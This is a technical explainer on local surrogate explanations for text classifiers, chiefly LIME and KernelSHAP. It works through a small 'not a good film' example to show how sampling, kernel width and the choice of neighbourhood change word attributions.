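# Local surrogate explanations and how to evaluate their faithfulness, conclusiveness and context sensitivity

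## What a local surrogate explanation is

In machine learning, a local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain a single prediction of a complex one. An analyst makes many slightly altered versions of the input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model, the local surrogate, to those outputs. The analyst then offers the surrogate as the reason for the prediction. When the input is text, the surrogate is usually a short list of words with a number beside each, and a reader will assume that the prediction depended on the words with the largest numbers.

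The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for texts and images in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original paper by January 2025.

### What a text classifier outputs

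A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative". The classifier computes a probability between 0 and 1 for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. It then predicts the class with the highest probability. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, write such a classifier as a function *f*: *X* → [0,1]^*C*, where *X* is the set of possible texts and *C* is the number of classes. With two classes, one probability is enough, since the other is 1 minus the first.

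A surrogate explanation covers one of these numbers at a time. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each separately, so *f*(*x*) is the probability of the class being explained. Using the probability reveals effects that the label can miss, because with two classes the label changes only when the probability crosses one half. If deleting a word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.3, the review is still labelled "negative", but the word had an effect. The model's probability may not match how often such reviews are actually positive, and a surrogate explanation does not test whether it does.

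### Black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. A neural network is typically a black box because it is too complicated. Its owner can print every weight and still not know why it classified a particular review as negative. A commercial model that customers can only query over the internet may be both too complicated and proprietary.

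Surrogate methods use a model only through its inputs and outputs. They give it a text and record the probability it returns, without examining the steps between. "Black box" in this sense describes a way of using a model, and an analyst may treat even a small decision tree as one. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, defended the restriction because it allows flexibility. When developers replace one model with another, the form of the explanation stays the same. The explanation can also use words where the model itself uses word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader. The drawback is that these methods can reveal only what shows up in the outputs for the texts that someone has tried.

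### Why ask about one prediction

People who want an explanation often want it for a single case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) mentions automated systems that decide whether someone gets a loan, a place on a graduate programme or a job interview. Many have argued that the people affected have a right to an explanation, and lawyers still debate what the European data protection regulation and the AI Act require. An applicant refused a loan wants to know why, and a summary of how the model treats applicants in general may not tell her. In the LIME paper's medical example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The doctor can then compare the list with what she knows about the patient.

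Developers have a further reason to want explanations, because a classifier can be accurate on average while relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a use of LIME, so it does not show how often LIME finds such words when a classifier relies on them.

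A *local* explanation of a prediction covers one input and the inputs close to it, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs or over a whole dataset. A correct global explanation can still mislead about a single case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, showed this with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species of iris. The classifier distinguishes *Iris setosa* from *versicolor* by its smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. Petal size therefore matters overall, but the direction of its effect depends on the flower, and an average over all the flowers would partly cancel the two effects. Conversely, a feature that hardly matters over the whole dataset may decide a single case.

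Most explanations in work on language are local. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* gives a practical reason for this in its 2026 comparison of methods: individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

Surrogate explanations are also *post-hoc*, meaning that the analyst produces them after training, without changing the model. The alternative is *built-in* explanation (also called "intrinsic" or "ante-hoc"), which uses a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treated the two as competing notions of what makes a model interpretable. Post-hoc methods can look inside the model rather than treat it as a black box. For example, mechanistic interpretability examines the inner workings of a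 trained model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reviews it alongside local explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain black boxes after the fact. Rudin argues against it for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, since it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. She also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

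Text is arguably the hardest case for this argument. In their paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues use sentiment analysis as an example of a task where it seems out of reach for a model to be both accurate and understandable as a whole. The vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules, and words interact, as in negation. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data and does not address these difficulties. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a better answer. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of human-readable concepts between the network and its output. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size whose developers used two to sixteen times as much computation. This result weakens the claim that language rules out built-in explanation,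 but someone who must explain a classifier that is already in use, or that they can query but not retrain, still needs a post-hoc explanation.

### Complex everywhere, simple nearby

Local surrogates rely on the idea that a function too complex to describe everywhere may be simple near one point. A curve with many bends looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a plane that a winding boundary divides into two regions, one for each class. A straight line can't follow the whole boundary, but it can follow the part near one marked point quite well. Elsewhere, they use the sentence "This is not bad" as a text example. They argue that one can explain why a model classifies that sentence as positive without being able to explain the complete sentiment model.

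Before LIME, Baehrens and colleagues explained single predictions by the gradient of the class probability, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each input feature increases. Other researchers trained a readable model to imitate a black box over all its inputs, or altered inputs and observed how the outputs changed. LIME combined these approaches for a single input. Each altered version of the input is a *perturbation*. The perturbations and their weights, which determine how much each one counts when the analyst fits the surrogate, make up the *neighbourhood*. With text, the analyst usually deletes words and observes how the classifier's confidence changes, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes.

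Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned the idea into a general definition. Let *f* be the black box, *x*₀ the input, and *G* a class of simple models. Let *ξ* be a random alteration of the input from a distribution *Z*, and let ℓ be a loss, i.e. a measure of how far two models disagree on the altered input. The local surrogate is then

*g*\* = argmin over *g* in *G* of E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*) ], with *ξ* ~ *Z*.

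A local surrogate explanation is the simple model whose outputs differ least from the black box's, on average, over the neighbourhood. The definition doesn't specify which models count as simple, which alterations count as near, or how to measure the difference. Han and colleagues showed that LIME and seven other popular methods, including several that use gradients, fit this definition with a linear surrogate and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

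A linear surrogate for text assigns each word a number, called its *attribution*. Its output is the sum of the attributions of the words that are present, plus a constant. A positive attribution counts towards the class in question and a negative one against it, as "no fatigue" counted against flu. If a word has an attribution of −0.4, the surrogate's output is 0.4 lower with the word than without it. The black box's own probability may not drop by the same amount, and the only way to find out is to run the black box.

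A model is not guaranteed to be simple near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in the LIME paper that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a decision function admits useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. With text, the region around the input also cannot be made arbitrarily small, because there is no arbitrarily small change to a sentence. If the changes are word deletions, the smallest one removes a whole word, which can reverse the meaning.

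### A classifier small enough to write out

Suppose a sentiment classifier takes "not a good film" as input, and "a" and "film" have no effect on its output. The four words can be kept or deleted in sixteen ways, but the output depends only on whether "not" and "good" are present, so four values fully describe the classifier's behavior on this sentence. The values below are invented.

| "not" | "good" | Example | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
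|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | "not a good film" | 0.1 | negative |
| absent | present | "a good film" | 0.9 | positive |
| present | absent | "not a film" | 0.3 | negative |
| absent | absent | "a film" | 0.6 | positive |

The prediction to explain is in the top row, where the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.1 and "negative" 0.9. Deleting "not" raises the probability of "positive" to 0.9. The effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. Without "not", adding "good" raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. With "not", it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, perhaps because "not good" is a clearer complaint than "not" alone. A list of attributions can give only one number for "good", so it can't show both effects separately.

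With a table like this, one can check any statement about how the classifier responds to deletions by looking up the row. A complete table is impractical for real classifiers, because a 200-word review has 2²⁰⁰ possible deletions and an analyst will try a few thousand at most.

### What one can ask of an explanation

Suppose that someone explains the 0.1 with a list of attributions. We can ask five questions about that list. The first is whether it matches the model, meaning that it reproduces the model's outputs and names the words that actually drove them. The second is whether it settles the prediction, so that the stated reasons fix the outcome whatever else in the text changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) raised this question about their own method, LIME, in *Nothing Else Matters*. LIME can shed some light on why a model expects a certain person to earn less than $50,000 a year,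 but it is not clear to which other people the same reasons apply. The third question is whether the list respects context, so that the number beside "good" reflects what "good" does alongside "not". The fourth is whether a second run would produce the same list, which it might not, since LIME draws its perturbations at random. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another way of constructing local surrogates, names a close match and stability under small changes as the two critical properties of a useful local explanation. Neither property involves a reader, so the fifth question is whether a person who has seen the list can use it, for example to predict how the classifier will judge "not a bad film".

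## How a surrogate is fitted to one text

LIME makes a specific choice of simple models, neighbourhood and loss, the three things that the general definition of a local surrogate leaves open.

### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as the solution of a minimisation problem:

*g*\* = argmin over *g* in *G* of *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

- *f* is again the black box's probability for the class in question, and *x* is the text.
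- *G* is the class of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees, and *g* is one of them.
- *π*ₓ(*z*) is the proximity of an altered text *z* to *x*. It is a positive weight, larger for closer texts.
- *L* is the loss over the neighbourhood that *π*ₓ defines.
- *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues take *G* to be the linear models and the loss to be a weighted sum of squared errors:

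*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each perturbation enters this sum in two forms. The black box receives the altered text, *z*, while the surrogate receives *z*′, a row of zeros and ones that records which of the original words remain.

For text, LIME's complexity penalty is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more. The analyst picks *K*, and LIME looks for the best fit within that limit, with no gradual tradeoff between accuracy and brevity.

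### From a sentence to a list of weights

Fitting a surrogate requires turning the objective into a procedure with specific numerical settings. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes what the published software does by default, and the LIME package's documentation lists the same main settings.

The software represents a text with *d* distinct words as a vector of *d* ones. Each entry covers every occurrence of one word, so if "good" appears ten times, setting its entry to zero deletes all ten. The documentation advises users to turn off this grouping if the classifier takes word order into account, as most neural classifiers do. Each entry then stands for a word in one position, and the software replaces a deleted word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap.

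For each sample, the software draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, with every number equally likely. It then deletes *s* words, with every set of that size equally likely. The default is 5,000 samples. The first row of the data is the original text.

**Querying the black box.** The software records the black box's probability for each altered text. The running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the black box, but not on the size of the training set. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples.

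**Weighting the samples.** The software measures the distance between the row of ones and the altered row as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. With *s* of *d* words deleted, this cosine distance is

*D* = 1 − √((*d* − *s*)/*d*)

and the weight of the sample is exp(−*D*²/2*ν*²), an exponential kernel whose width *ν* is 0.25 by default. (The software calls this width 25, because it multiplies the distance by 100.) For the four words of "not a good film", the defaults work out as follows.

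| Words deleted | Different texts | Share of samples | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

A quarter of the samples for "not a good film" are empty texts, but they get very little weight. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many words are missing. LIME therefore gives "a good film" and "not good film" the same weight, although removing "not" reverses the meaning and removing "a" only drops an article.

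Finding the best set of *K* words for the surrogate would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximated it with the lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to zero. The package now uses simpler methods by default. If the user asks for six words or fewer, it adds words to the model one at a time. If the user asks for more (the default is ten), it fits the model on all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights.

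**Fitting the regression.** On the selected words, the software runs a weighted ridge regression. It chooses the constant and the word weights *β* that minimise

Σ *πᵢ* · (*yᵢ* − *β*·*zᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*β*‖²

where *yᵢ* is the black box's output for sample *i*, *zᵢ* is that sample's row of zeros and ones (with a further 1 for the constant), and *λ* is 1. The second term pulls the weights towards zero. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words it makes almost no difference, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis.

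The fitted weights are the attributions. The software sorts them by absolute value and also returns the constant and the surrogate's output for the original text.

### The weights for "not a good film"

The running example is small enough to fit by hand if each combination of "not" and "good" gets equal weight, which is simpler than LIME's own weighting. A word's attribution is then the average change in the black box's output from adding that word.

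Adding "not" changes the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.1 if "good" is there, and from 0.6 to 0.3 if it isn't. The changes are −0.8 and −0.3, and their average is −0.55. Adding "good" changes the probability by −0.2 if "not" is there and by +0.3 if it isn't, which averages to +0.05. The constant, or intercept, has to make the surrogate's average output equal the black box's average of 0.475, so it is 0.725. The surrogate is

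*g* = 0.725 − 0.55 · [“not” is present] + 0.05 · [“good” is present]

The intercept of 0.725 is the surrogate's output when both words are deleted. It is a fitted value that the black box never returned; the black box gives 0.6 in that case. The weight of −0.55 correctly shows that "not" pushes strongly towards "negative", but no single deletion changes the black box's output by 0.55. "Good" shifts the probability by at least 0.2 in every text here, although its weight of +0.05 suggests that it barely matters.

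For the full sentence, the surrogate gives 0.725 − 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.225, whereas the black box gives 0.1. Both classify it as "negative". LIME's objective does not force the two numbers to agree, even for the text that the analyst wants to explain.

### What LIME converges to

Because LIME samples at random, one could ask whether its weights settle down as the number of samples grows, and on what. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they do, for any black box with bounded outputs. Leaving out the word-selection step, they derived the limit in closed form. For word *j* it is

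*βⱼ* = (1/*c*) · ( *σ*₁ E[*πf*] + *σ*₂ E[*πzⱼf*] + *σ*₃ Σ E[*πzₖf*] )

where the sum runs over all the other words *k*. The three kinds of average are the black box's weighted output over all samples, over samples that keep word *j*, and over samples that keep another word. The numbers *c*, *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and *σ*₃ depend only on the kernel width and the number of distinct words.

One consequence is that explanations add up. If a black box is the sum of two models, its LIME weights are the sum of theirs. This makes it possible to work out what LIME's defaults give for the running example. The classifier's four outputs are the same as

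*f* = 0.6 − 0.3 · [“not”] + 0.3 · [“good”] − 0.5 · [“not” and “good”]

where each bracket is 1 if the words are present and 0 otherwise. LIME returns a single-word term unchanged. For a term that needs two words out of four, the closed form gives about 0.64 to each of the two and −0.08 to each of the others. The attribution of "not" is therefore −0.3 − 0.5 × 0.64, or about −0.62, and that of "good" is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.64, or about −0.02. "A" and "film" each get +0.04, although they have no effect on the classifier at all. The small positive weight of "good" in the hand calculation has become a small negative one, purely because the samples count differently.

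The formula becomes easier to interpret if the kernel is so wide that all samples count about equally. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give this limit as

*βⱼ* ≈ 3 · ( E[*f* | word *j* kept] − the average of E[*f* | word *k* kept] over all words *k* )

A word gets a large weight if the black box's average output is higher when that word is kept than when a typical word is kept. The factor 3 corrects for the way LIME samples. Suppose the black box returns 1 if a long text contains "awful" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 among samples that keep "awful" and about two thirds among samples that keep some other word, because a sample that keeps one word probably keeps most of the others. The difference is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct weight of 1.

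Mardaoui and Garreau used these formulas to check LIME against models whose workings they already knew, starting with small decision trees that test for the presence of words. One tree returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, the formula gives a weight of 0.7 to "food", which is enough on its own to make the tree return 1. It gives 0.2 to each of the other two words and almost zero to every remaining word. In 100 runs of LIME with default settings on a 35-word Yelp review, the weights matched the theory.

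The second kind was a linear model on TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that occur often in the text and rarely elsewhere. LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. The constant is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly. The proof assumes a wide kernel, but LIME's output at the default width closely matched the predicted weights.

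These results rule out the worry that LIME might fail even on models simple enough to interpret directly. They guarantee less about a particular run. The number of samples the convergence theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/*ν*²), and at the default width the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The theorem therefore can't show that 5,000 samples are enough. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, which used short reviews and simple models.

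### What remains unproved for transformers

The closed form covers any black box with bounded outputs, including a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. But it uses averages of the black box's outputs, and for a transformer there is no simple way to calculate these from the network's parameters. The formula therefore gives the regression's solution but doesn't connect it to what happens inside the network.

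Lopardo and colleagues took this step for a much smaller network with a single layer of attention. Attention gives each word a share *α* of a total of 1, and the layer averages the words' "value" vectors *v* in these proportions. A final linear layer *W* turns the average into a score. With one attention unit, or head, and a long text of distinct words, LIME's weight for the word in position *t* is approximately

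1.5 · *W*(*αₜvₜ* − *α*ₕ,ₜ*v*ₕ,ₜ)

where the terms with *h* belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. LIME thus compares what the word contributes to the score with what the placeholder would contribute. If the network attends strongly to a word but the final layer cancels its effect, LIME gives it a weight near zero, apart from the placeholder's own contribution. A display of the attention shares would highlight the word anyway. Lopardo and colleagues count this in LIME's favour.

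The proof does not extend to models with several layers, where approximation errors could build up from one layer to the next, or to the non-linear steps between layers in real transformers. It also treats each word as one token, the unit in which a transformer reads text, whereas real models often split a word into several tokens.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME's authors had chosen its kernel and penalty by rule of thumb. They asked which choices would follow from stated requirements instead. Their answer, KernelSHAP, is the same linear regression on zeros and ones, with no penalty and a different kernel. For a sample that keeps *k* of *M* words, the weight is

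*π*(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / ( C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*) )

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *M*. With four words, a sample that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4, and a sample that keeps two has weight 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily as more words disappear, but these are symmetric: a text with one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing. Han and colleagues show that one can also draw the samples in these proportions, in which case they need no further weights.

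For the full text and the empty text, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the black box exactly on both. The match on the full text is the property that Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*:

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + … + *φ*_M

Here *φ*₀ is the black box's output for the empty text and the other *φ*s are the attributions. Local accuracy guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the black box's output for the text being explained and *φ*₀. Despite its name, the property concerns only this one text, not its neighbours. It also doesn't determine how to divide the difference. In the running example the difference is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and giving −0.25 to each of "not" and "good" would also satisfy local accuracy.

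Two more requirements determine the division. *Missingness* requires that anything absent from the original input get an attribution of zero. *Consistency* requires that a word's attribution not fall if the black box changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the black box's output when that word is added, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

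In the running example, "not" is added before "good" in half of the orders and changes the output by −0.3. In the other half it is added after "good" and changes the output by −0.8. The average is −0.55, the same as in the hand calculation, and "good" again gets +0.05. The two methods agree because each gives equal weight to the same two changes, and "a" and "film" never change the output. Only the intercept differs, because it is now the black box's true output of 0.6, and 0.6 − 0.55 + 0.05 gives exactly 0.1.

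| Text | Black box | Equal-weight fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not a good film" | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| "a good film" | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| "not a film" | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| "a film" | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.6 |

KernelSHAP matches the model exactly on two texts but is wrong by 0.25 on the other two, while the equal-weight fit is wrong by 0.125 on all four. KernelSHAP therefore gives a worse estimate of what happens when "not" is deleted, even though the two fits give identical attributions.

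With three interacting words, the equal-weight fit and KernelSHAP can give different attributions. Take a black box that returns 1 only if three particular words are all present. Each word changes the output in one of the four combinations of the other two, so the equal-weight fit gives it 1/4. If the words are added in random order, each has a one-in-three chance of being last and changing the output to 1, so KernelSHAP gives it 1/3.

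Exact Shapley values require the black box's output for all 2^*M* combinations of a text's *M* words, which is generally impractical beyond about twenty words. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of these combinations, as LIME does. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* cites LIME's speed relative to exact SHAP as one reason LIME remains popular.

### One family, several choices

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) places LIME and KernelSHAP in one family with several methods that use a network's gradients or internal signals. All produce a linear surrogate with a constant and one attribution for each feature. In this scheme, LIME is the general method for fitting such a surrogate to perturbations, and KernelSHAP is the special case with the Shapley kernel and no penalty.

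Sarpong and Commey sort the family by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference input to compare with, what path to follow from the reference to the input, how to distribute the perturbations, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through a network. Different methods depend on different choices, and the important ones for a black-box method on text are the meaning of absence and the distribution of perturbations. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as the black box's expected output given the words that remain, averaged over whatever might have filled the gaps. The calculation above deleted the words instead, so KernelSHAP with Lundberg and Lee's definition could give different numbers for the same sentence.

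The survey therefore concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that studies should report their choices along with their results. It also holds that when two methods with different choices disagree, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. The running example suggests that disagreement can also reflect the model. If a black box's output were a sum of separate word effects, any reasonable kernel would recover the same weights, as long as the methods removed words in the same way. LIME's defaults give "good" a weight of −0.02, while KernelSHAP gives it +0.05. If such a gap is too large to be sampling noise, it is evidence that the words interact, though it does not show which weight is better.

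### Trees and rules instead of weights

A surrogate can also be a decision tree, as in LORE, a method for tabular data. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) describes how LORE generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm that balances cases with the same predicted class against cases with a different one, then fits a tree to them. The input's path through the tree becomes an if-then rule that explains the prediction, and other paths yield the smallest changes that would reverse it. A tree can express an interaction directly, for example by testing for "not" first and then treating "good" differently on each branch. Lampridis and colleagues adapted the idea to short texts in a system called XSPELLS. A neural network compresses the text into 500 numbers, XSPELLS varies these numbers, and the network turns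 the 200 nearest variants back into sentences for the black box to classify. XSPELLS then fits a tree to the results and uses it to help choose five sentences that get the same label as the original and five that get a different one. The user sees these sentences and their most frequent words but not the tree, because its tests refer to the 500 numbers and would mean nothing to a reader. The tree agreed with the black box on 97 to 98% of the neighbours, against 62 to 92% for LIME, but Lampridis and colleagues measured this on the same neighbours they had used to grow the tree. The sentences are also less natural than intended. One of those offered to explain a negative film review reads "It has ever under trash without to a familiar". Other surrogates use a rule without a tree. Anchors, for example, searches for a few words that are enough to keep the prediction the same.

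## What counts as near the input

In the running example, "good" had a weight of +0.05 when every combination of "not" and "good" counted equally, and −0.02 with LIME's defaults. Neither number is a mistake, because "local" has no definite meaning until the analyst has fixed a sampling distribution and a kernel. A different choice can change the sign of a word's weight, and so reverse the explanation.

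### The size of the neighbourhood

Suppose the analyst keeps each word of "not a good film" with probability *p*, independently of the others, and gives all samples equal weight. If *p* is close to 1, few samples lack more than one word, and the neighbourhood is small. If *p* is 0.5, all sixteen versions are equally likely. Because the deletions are independent, a word's weight is still the average effect of adding it. For "good" that effect is −0.2 if "not" is present, which now happens with probability *p*, and +0.3 otherwise. The weight of "good" is therefore

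*β* = −0.2*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 − 0.5*p*

and the same steps give −0.3 − 0.5*p* for "not".

| Chance of keeping each word | Weight of "not" | Weight of "good" | Surrogate's output for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.55 | +0.05 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.105 |
| close to 1 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Depending on *p*, a reader would conclude that "good" slightly favours "positive", that it is irrelevant, or that it counts against "positive". Each row is the correct least-squares fit for its neighbourhood. As *p* approaches 1, the weights approach the effects of deleting a single word from the full sentence, and the surrogate's output approaches the black box's output of 0.1.

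A surrogate fitted to a small neighbourhood can be inaccurate further from the input. At *p* = 0.9, the surrogate gives "a film" a value of 1.005, which is not a possible probability, while the black box gives 0.6. A larger neighbourhood is better for finding out what happens when several words change.

An analyst can get the same effect by changing the kernel width. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, proved this for the form of LIME that they describe for images, which draws every combination of kept and removed features with equal probability. A sample with *m* features missing gets the weight exp(−*m*/*σ*²), where *σ* is the kernel width. This is equivalent to keeping each feature with probability

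*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−1/*σ*²))

and using no weights. The *p* of 0.6 at which "good" vanishes corresponds to a width of about 1.57, and 0.9 corresponds to about 0.67. LIME's text software samples words and measures distance differently, but the sign of "good" depends on the width there too. With a very wide kernel its weight would be about +0.09, instead of the −0.02 at the default width.

The reversal also occurs with real classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's weight for the word "came" in one document was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width, and they considered the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects.

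Narrowing the kernel also wastes samples. With 20 features and a width of 0.25, only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one feature, and Tan and colleagues calculate that even a sample with one missing feature has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The penalty term in the regression then dominates, which pulls the attributions towards zero and makes them vary between random seeds. Tan and colleagues instead draw samples with the probability *p* above, so that nearby samples are common and need no weights. The result converges to the same limit with far fewer samples, but the analyst still has to choose *p*.

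### The centre of the neighbourhood

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) argues for centring the neighbourhood on the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, rather than on the input. The paper deals with numerical data, for which LIME draws samples from the range of the whole dataset and relies on the kernel to make the fit local. On an artificial dataset with two features, the black box's boundary ran in a different direction near each of three scattered points, but LIME's surrogates for those points had similar slopes because features that mattered across the dataset hid those that mattered locally.

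Laugel and colleagues' method generates points in a growing sphere around the input until one gets a different label. It then draws the training samples uniformly from a second sphere, centred on that point, and fits the surrogate to them. They compared this with LIME at its default kernel width and at the best narrower width for each dataset. They scored how well each surrogate separated the black box's two classes in a small ball around the original input, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On credit card data, default LIME scored 0.67, the narrower kernel 0.70 and their method 0.85. On tennis match data, the narrower kernel did slightly worse than the default (0.83 against 0.85), and their method reached 0.98. Narrowing the kernel is therefore not enough if the samples are drawn from the wrong place.

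However, moving the centre also changes what the explanation describes. The nearest text to "not a good film" with a different label is "a good film". In a small neighbourhood around "a good film", "not" is usually absent, so "good" gets a weight of about +0.3. Around the original sentence, "good" gets about −0.2. The first weight describes the effect of "good" just across the boundary, but someone who asks why the classifier rejected "not a good film" probably wants the second. "Not" gets about −0.8 in both neighbourhoods, so either explanation shows which word to delete to change the label.

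### Deleted words and broken text

A neighbourhood made by deleting words contains a lot of text that nobody would write, such as "not a" or "good", whatever its size and centre. These fragments are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, so a classifier trained on whole sentences may not handle them sensibly. If the black box behaves oddly on them, the surrogate will reproduce that behaviour in its explanation of a prediction about a normal sentence.

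*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much deleting words lowers the accuracy of classifiers built on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews and by 4.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On LIME's samples, which lack about half their words on average, it fell by 16.4 and 25.7 points. Broken grammar does not account for all of this, since deleting "not" from a review may also change its meaning. Still, the figures suggest that the problem is minor for methods that remove one word at a time and potentially serious for LIME.

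Deletion also limits what an explanation can reveal. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a short text yields few distinct samples. The regression can use all sixteen samples that deletion produces from "not a good film", but none of them shows how the classifier would react to "not a bad film".

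### Generating and editing whole sentences

XSPELLS addressed both problems by generating new sentences, but it chose its variations at random. In *XPROAX*, Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) guided the search with counterfactuals, here meaning texts that the black box puts in the other class. They trained a network on 200,000 unlabelled reviews to turn a text into a code of 128 numbers and back, so that similar texts get similar codes.

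XPROAX first searches a collection of real reviews for the 25 counterfactuals whose codes are closest to the input's, and uses these as landmarks. It picks two landmarks at random, moves from one code to the other in ten steps, and turns each intermediate code into a sentence for the black box to classify. From the code of each sentence that is still a counterfactual, it then moves in steps towards the input's code and keeps the sentences generated along the way. The closest counterfactual found becomes a landmark for the next round. The search stops when successive rounds find nothing closer or when it reaches a set limit. XPROAX then fits a linear surrogate to equal numbers of nearby sentences from each class.

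Because the new sentences contain new words, the surrogate can give weights to words that are not in the input. For example, a random forest classified the review "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROAX both identified "worth" as the reason, but XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which is not in the review. Cai and colleagues inferred that the forest can handle negation but has trouble with the spelling "n't". Deleting words from the review could not have suggested this. Their inference goes a little too far, because the forest may treat "not" as a negative word wherever it appears.

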